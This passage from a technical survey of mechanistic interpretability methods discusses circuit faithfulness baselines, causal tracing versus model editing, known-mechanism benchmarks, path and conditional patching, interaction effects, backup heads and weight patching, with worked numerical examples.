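| More damaging to remove than a random part of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These circuits are clearly better than random selections, but they are incomplete, because none performed as well as its full model. Some also contain unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the John and Mary circuit and 50% from the one for years with little loss of faithfulness.

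For both GPT-2 circuits, the removal test surprisingly showed more damage from replacing only the circuit with corrupted values than from replacing everything in the model. Setting the values to zero did not produce this effect. One possible reason is that the model also contains heads that lower the right answer's logit. If these heads stay active while the circuit is gone, they can push the output further from the original than a fully corrupted run would.

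Shi and colleagues built each random circuit from complete paths, which they generated by random walks from the input to the output. Equal size alone would not have made the comparison fair. If a researcher picked connections at random, many would lead nowhere, and a set with no complete path from input to output cannot transmit anything about the prompt. Any connected circuit that raised the right answer's score could beat such a set.

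The random circuits were not matched to the published ones for depth, and random walks can favour late components. Suppose a model has one component per layer, each component connects to all later ones, and each step of the walk chooses with equal probability among the later components and the output. The walk then passes through the last component with probability 1/2, the second-last with probability 1/3 and the tenth from the end with probability 1/11. A published circuit from the middle layers would be compared with random circuits made largely of late connections, so the result could reflect depth as well as the choice of components.

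A stricter comparison would replace each component with another of the same type, in the same layer and with the same number of connections. Wiring alone would then produce no average difference between the circuit and its substitutes. The three heads within a layer of TabPFN-2.5 could replace one another in this way.

No other node can serve as a control for an architectural bottleneck, because none has the same position in the wiring. In the invented network with ten branches, for example, only one node adds up the branches. The researcher therefore has to compare the same node under other weights, or use a donor or task for which an explanation based on the wiring and one based on a learned mechanism predict different results.

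### What the layer number predicts by itself

Depth can also serve as a baseline for claims about a patching curve's usefulness. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which feed-forward layers to edit when changing a fact in a model, and their editing method, ROME, works well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the tracing results predicted where it would work.

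They took 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and tried to replace the fact with a false one by editing each of those layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in these scores that each factor explained:

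| Information used to predict success | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Tracing adds 0.1 percentage points once the layer is known. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

The 94.7% is probably due largely to a single layer. Average scores were above 96% at every layer except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. The architecture may explain why layer 28 is different. ROME fits its edit to the vector at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry a change from there to the end of the prompt.

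Hase and colleagues' further tests make the conclusion less dependent on this one layer. They used four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relation was strongest for the goal of restoring the right answer to a prompt with added noise, which closely resembles causal tracing. They also found little relation in GPT-2 XL, with another set of facts and with a localisation method that sets states to zero.

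One reply, from Hase and colleagues themselves, is that where a fact is stored and where it can be edited are different questions. Tracing shows which states carry the fact as the model answers, whereas editing shows where new weights can override it. Because later layers receive the sum of everything before them, a strong addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contributed. On this view, a fact could be stored in many layers but is stored in only some of them.

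The reply defends causal tracing against the objection that it found the wrong location. It also means that a successful edit at a traced layer does not confirm the location, because edits succeed at almost every other layer too.

### Networks with a known mechanism

The controls so far can show that a method detects a mechanism where there is none. A positive control tests whether the method misses a mechanism that is there, by applying it to a network whose mechanism researchers already know. *Tracr* (2023) provides such networks by translating a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so that every step of the program has a known place in the network.

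Shi and colleagues applied their strictest tests to two of these networks, one that reverses a sequence and one that calculates the proportion of tokens that are the letter x. They tested whether the circuit performed as well as the whole network, whether the rest of the network kept any information about the task, and whether any connection was unnecessary. Both compiled circuits passed all three tests, so the standard is possible to meet, but none of the four circuits from trained models passed all three.

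Compiled weights differ from those produced by ordinary training. *InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise with 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits. On these networks, a search that removes connections one at a time after patching them found the true circuit much better than methods that train a mask over the components or connections. The search was not significantly better statistically than a faster gradient-based approximation.

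Each of these networks does only one task, whereas a language model does many with the same components. *InterpBench* presents its collection as a minimum requirement, arguing that a method that fails on such simple networks will not be reliable on large ones. Success on the simple networks is weaker evidence about how a method will perform on large models, because they lack most of what makes large models hard to analyse.

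Bayat Makou and colleagues found no separate mechanisms for common and rare tokens in their circuit search. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit search detected the difference in all six. This makes the negative result more credible, though the search could still have missed very small differences.

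MIB combines several of these controls. It fixes the donor for every prompt, so that all methods are compared on the same contrasts, and keeps part of its test data private. It compares each method's circuits with random ones, and it includes a network trained to complete the John and Mary sentence using a known circuit. The table shows two scores for that task. The first measures how far circuits of various sizes fall short of or overshoot the behaviour of GPT-2 Small, where 0 is best. The second is the AUROC for ranking the known circuit's connections above the others.

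| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient approximation, best version on the known circuit | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching each connection separately gave the best circuits for GPT-2, but in a network whose circuit was known, it ranked the true connections lower than random scores did. The approximation, which is used only because it takes less computation, did far better there. Without that network, Mueller and colleagues would have had only the first column, where both methods look almost perfect.

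They suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it took so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. They also note that the effect of patching one connection alone may not predict the effect of changing several together, a limitation that more examples would not remove.

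## Blocking paths and patching two sites together

Patching one site at a time can't distinguish a site that produces a signal from one that only passes it on, because a late state includes the results of earlier steps. To tell them apart, a researcher can restrict the patch to particular paths or patch two sites in the same run.

### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that mapped GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentence about John and Mary, used a technique called path patching. It measures how strongly one attention head (the sender) affects a later component (the receiver) without the help of any heads in between:

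1. The researcher stores every head's output on the original prompt and the sender's output on a second prompt.
2. The model runs on the original prompt with the sender's output from the second prompt, while every other head keeps its original output. The researcher saves the value this gives at the receiver.
3. The model runs on the original prompt again with only that saved value inserted at the receiver. Everything after the receiver runs as usual.

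The feed-forward layers recalculate their outputs in step 2, so the measured effect includes routes through them. If the receiver is the readout, the result is the sender's direct effect on the answer. Suppose an ordinary patch of an early head moves the logit difference by 4, but patching only its path to the readout moves it by 0.5. Then most of the head's effect depends on later heads.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalized path patching into a way to state and test claims about where a model's behavior is located. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this version can handle any number of paths. The architecture still guarantees some results. A path from a later layer back to an earlier one has no effect, whatever the weights, and patching every path from the changed input to the output gives the total effect.

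Another way to block a path is to stop some tokens from attending to others. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, did this in Laya, a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed before it. When the researchers moved the right option's name to a wrong description, a fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with that name in 67% of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question or to the other options had no effect. The architecture allows all these connections, so the model must have learned which ones to rely on.

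Another version, trained with shuffled names, followed the name in only 11% of questions. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention from the markers to the descriptions in versions trained this way, the share rose to 56–58%. The block left the names as almost the only clue, so the rise shows that these versions could still use names, but not how much names had influenced them before the block.

### The two peaks in a diffusion language model

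Conditional patching restores one site while holding another at its corrupted value. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) uses it to study how LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model, recalls facts. LLaDA-8B learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and each position can draw on the tokens before and after it.

In the clean run, the researchers hid only the answer, such as the city in a sentence about a landmark. In the corrupted run, they hid the landmark's name too. They then restored clean states at the name's tokens, ten layers at a time, and measured the probability of the right answer. Recovery peaked in layers 0–8 and again in layers 18–25.

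The two peaks could reflect parallel routes, either of which is enough to produce the answer, or successive stages of one route. The next table compares the results each arrangement would produce in an ideal case with the averages for 550 facts. "Blocked" means the researchers held the name tokens' states at their corrupted values.

| Layers restored | Parallel routes | Successive stages | LLaDA-8B |
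|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Late | 100% | 100% | 101.2% |
| Early, with late blocked | 100% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Late, with early blocked | 100% | 100% | 101.2% |

Only the third row distinguishes the two arrangements, and it shows that the early states affect the answer almost entirely through the late ones. Guo and colleagues also count the last row as evidence, but it has to match the second row in any network. In the corrupted run, the early states already have their corrupted values, and restoring later states cannot change those values, so blocking the early states has no effect.

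The architecture does not guarantee the 1.9% result. Late states at the name's tokens must be computed from the early ones, but attention could have carried the fact to other tokens before layer 18, bypassing the block. If the model had moved everything it needed to the hidden answer's position by layer 10, blocking layers 18–25 at the name would have made no difference. In LLaDA-8B, the forced handover to that position happened only at about layers 25 to 28.

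The late result, by contrast, is largely predictable. Restoring the name's tokens at the input must recover 100%, and recovery stays near that level as long as other tokens have taken in little information that matters for the answer. The blocking test suggests this was still true at layer 18, so restoring the name's states there would recover nearly everything even if the late layers only passed the information along.

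Restoring only what a layer adds to the residual stream is a better test of what that layer produces. When Guo and colleagues restored only feed-forward outputs, recovery was 91.7% for the early layers but 20.7% for the late ones. No single feed-forward layer in either range recovered more than about 3%, and the researchers call the late peak an artefact of adding up many small effects in a ten-layer window. The early outputs clearly matter more, but they may restore the landmark's identity as well as the fact about it, so the result doesn't prove that the model looks up the fact in the early layers.

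It is also uncertain whether the late layers merely pass the fact on. In the feed-forward version of the blocking test, recovery fell from 91.7% to 14.8%. If the researchers blocked only the late feed-forward outputs, the residual stream could still have carried the signal past them, and the drop would mean that these layers contribute something the answer depends on.

The blocking test also doesn't show how much of this arrangement came from training. The architecture allows values other than 1.9%, so the result depends on LLaDA-8B's weights, but random weights might also keep most of the information at the name's tokens for many layers. Guo and colleagues found a similar early peak and late handover in Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model. Both models had learned to recall facts, so their similarity doesn't show how much training contributed.

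### Combinations that single-site patching does not reach

Conditional patching sets two sites at once, which produces combinations of states that patching either site alone does not. Kadu and colleagues show that two possible mechanisms sometimes differ only in these combinations.

Suppose head A feeds head B, and B's output equals A's unless the researcher overrides it. Both heads output 0 in the original run. The model's output is A + B in mechanism 1 and A + B + A × (B − A) in mechanism 2.

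| What the researcher sets | A | B | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A to 2, B to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| A to 2, B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Patching one head at a time gives the same results for both mechanisms, whatever values the researcher chooses, because the extra term in mechanism 2 is zero when A keeps its original value or when B follows A. But after A has changed, B can affect the output differently in the two mechanisms. With A at 2, moving B from 0 to 3 raises the output by 3 in mechanism 1 and by 9 in mechanism 2.

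Kadu and colleagues measure this difference with a four-point test. They take B's effect after A has changed and subtract B's effect with A at its original value. The result is 3 − 3 = 0 for mechanism 1 and 9 − 3 = 6 for mechanism 2. If the result is zero for every tested combination, B's effect stays the same when A changes.

How much single-site patching can miss depends on how the sites are connected. Kadu and colleagues considered all polynomial mechanisms of degree three or less. With straight-line connections, as in the example, single-site patching misses 30.0% of the dimensions of this set for two sites and 71.4% for five. If a normalization step connects two sites, single-site patching can miss only terms of degree five or higher, and if a softmax (the function that sets attention weights) connects them, it can't miss any polynomial term.

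In real networks, the outputs don't fall exactly on such lines, so single-site patching could always detect these interactions at least weakly. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each pair, they used the connection between the layers to predict which interaction would be hardest to detect. In 171 runs, this interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. In 180, its gain in visibility exceeded that of 95% of randomly chosen interactions. These figures measure how visible an interaction would be if the network had one, but not whether it does. The researchers also note that they reduced each layer's output to a single number and devised the analysis after collecting the data.

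They then applied the four-point test to the circuit for the John and Mary sentence in GPT-2 Small. B was one of the name movers, the late heads that copy the right name to the output. A was one of the earlier heads that make name movers attend less to the repeated name. In the median run, changing A altered B's effect by an average of only 2.62% of its typical size across 256 combinations. The largest change in a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits the researchers had set in advance.

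They still call the result exploratory, because their plan also required a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task. Most of the effects in those heads were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding errors, so the comparison was inconclusive. The test is also narrow because it set the name mover's output directly. This left out the main way the earlier heads are thought to influence name movers, which is by changing where the name movers attend. The test does show that the rest of the model combines the two heads' outputs almost by simple addition.

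### Interactions in ordinary patching

Interactions also affect the results of patching a single component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same four-point comparison to a component and everything that bypasses it. In a transformer, this bypass always includes the residual stream. Denoising measures the component's effect while the bypass is corrupted, and noising measures it while the bypass is clean. If *Y* is the output measure, the interaction is the difference between the two effects:

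noising effect − denoising effect = *Y*(all clean) − *Y*(only the component clean) − *Y*(only the component corrupted) + *Y*(all corrupted)

At a complete cut, nothing that differs between the runs bypasses the site, so the interaction is zero and both effects equal T. At other sites, the interaction can be large. One name mover head in GPT-2 Small had a denoising effect of 2.575 logits, the largest of all 144 heads, but a noising effect of only 0.294 logits, the twelfth largest. The heads that help detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring them alone has almost no effect, because they work through other heads that are still corrupted.

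The size of the interaction depends heavily on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.919. When it used three different names, so that none was repeated, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was as low as 0.15. The most important head in a heat map can therefore change with the direction of patching, even though the architecture and weights stay the same.

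These large interactions are consistent with the 2.62% that Kadu and colleagues found. They are between one head and the rest of the network, and later heads can respond to the change. The four-point test instead fixed the outputs of two particular heads.

Interactions also help explain why Shi and colleagues found that corrupting only the circuit did more damage than corrupting the whole model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the comparison with heads, replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had been replaced.

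### When patching and ablation disagree

Ablation and patching can disagree even when components don't interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simplified network whose components add their contributions to the output. Patching a component changes the output by the difference between its contributions in the donor and receiving runs. Ablating it removes its whole contribution in the receiving run, so either effect can be large while the other is small.

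Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 in the receiving run and 1 in the donor run. The network outputs "no" if their sum is negative and "yes" if it is positive, so it outputs "no" in the receiving run, where the sum is −1. Copying either component from the donor gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the output to "yes". Removing either one leaves −0.5, so the output is still "no". Conversely, a component that contributes the same large amount in both runs has no patching effect, but removing it could change the output.

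Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. Patching the output of the first feed-forward layer recovered a median of 104.3% of the effect and changed the answer in 85% of cases. Yet 57% of answers remained correct after Khemais removed the relevant directions from that layer's weights. The layer still mattered, since the other 43% were wrong, but the ablation alone would have made it look much less important than the patch did.

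The theorem is exact only if removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In a real transformer, removing an attention head also changes the input to the feed-forward part that follows it. Across 39 ablations in small transformers, the simplified model's predictions tended to be worse when this side effect was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83).

Ablation and patching can also point to different layers. When Gupta and colleagues compared head 2 across the layers of TabPFN-2.5, they found that ablation had the largest effect in the first layer and patching had the largest effect in the seventh. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that removing heads may simply disrupt the model, and that patching can change a response that other components would preserve after an ablation.

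### Backup components

*Interpretability in the Wild* found that eight backup heads compensated when the name movers were removed as a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

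The residual stream cannot explain this resilience by itself. It carries earlier information past the missing heads, but it does not copy a name from an earlier token to the last one. Other heads have to do that, and their weights determine whether they can. A flat ablation curve can therefore mean that one learned mechanism is compensating for the loss of another. Backups cannot compensate for a complete cut. If a researcher replaces the readout with a fixed value, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

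A backup component may be impossible to detect while the main component is working. Suppose the output is *p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*, where *p* is the main component's value and *b* is the backup's, and both equal 1. Changing *b* has no effect because it is multiplied by zero, so in the intact network the backup looks like a component with no connection to the output. But if *p* is set to 0, the output equals *b*. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network can always distinguish a backup from a disconnected component.

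To solve this, they ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so general disruption does not explain the result. The ranking's average precision was 0.557, so it still included false positives near the top.

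Some of the documented backups don't behave like backups in every test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers barely changed the effects of three of them. It increased the effect of a fourth from 0.05 to 0.31, and a fifth went from lowering the right answer's advantage by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a different explanation, in which ablating a head also removes an opposing effect that a later component was already having. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference and a later component always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds, so that together they contribute 3. Removing the head also removes the later component's −2, so the output falls by 3 instead of 5. This smaller drop can be mistaken for another component switching on to supply the missing 2.

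To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of one or two neurons that account for more than half of the effect when a language model judges statements true or false. In four models, they examined 81 later directions that these neurons could influence. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the strength of the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the John and Mary sentence, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test also changed roughly linearly, and all seven heads were counterweights.

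A straight line is evidence against a component that switches on suddenly, but it doesn't rule out a backup. A backup could contribute nothing at the signal's normal strength in the intact model and steadily more as the signal weakens, which would also produce a straight line.

### Copying weights to find where a behaviour originates

All these methods change states while the model is running, so they can miss weights that shape the signal further upstream. Sun and colleagues look for such weights with their method, Weight Patching, which moves weights from an instruction-trained model into its base model. Because free-form answers have no single right token to measure, Sun and colleagues first found the average direction in which an instruction shifts the trained model's residual stream. They score each component by how far moving its weights brings the base model's state towards that direction,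 as a share of the gap between the two models.

For comparison, they copied each component's activation from the trained model into the base model on the same prompt. When the instruction was to answer in capital letters, copying activations mainly identified heads in the middle layers, whereas copying weights mainly identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the middle heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. This fits the view that the early neurons produce the signal and the middle heads gather it.

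Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons feed into the 20 most important middle heads. On average, 34–37% of these neurons, depending on the model, were among those they had identified directly with Weight Patching. This overlap supports their account, but the two searches are not independent because both rely on the same changes in the weights.

A head can get a low score even if training made it important. If a head has learned to gather a signal, moving its weights alone into the base model gives it little to gather, because the neurons that produce the signal still have their old weights. Weight Patching can therefore miss interactions between weights, much as single-site patching can miss interactions between states. The method may also underrate heads because Sun and colleagues moved all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, since heads can share keys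 and values.

Weight Patching requires two models with the same architecture, and it can locate only what differs between them. The source that Weight Patching identifies also depends on the size of the components a researcher moves. Sun and colleagues studied six instruction tasks and left out others for which they could not find a reliable direction. Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days of computing. A gradient approximation took 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test.

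Some changes in a model's behavior may have no single source. Khan and colleagues copied half the layers of the Laya version trained with shuffled names into the ordinary fine-tuned version, which follows names much more often. Copying the first half closed 66% of the gap between the two versions, and copying the second half closed 65%. A researcher who had tried only one half could have mistaken it for the origin of the change. In another pair of models, the first half closed 21% of the gap and the second half closed 45%.
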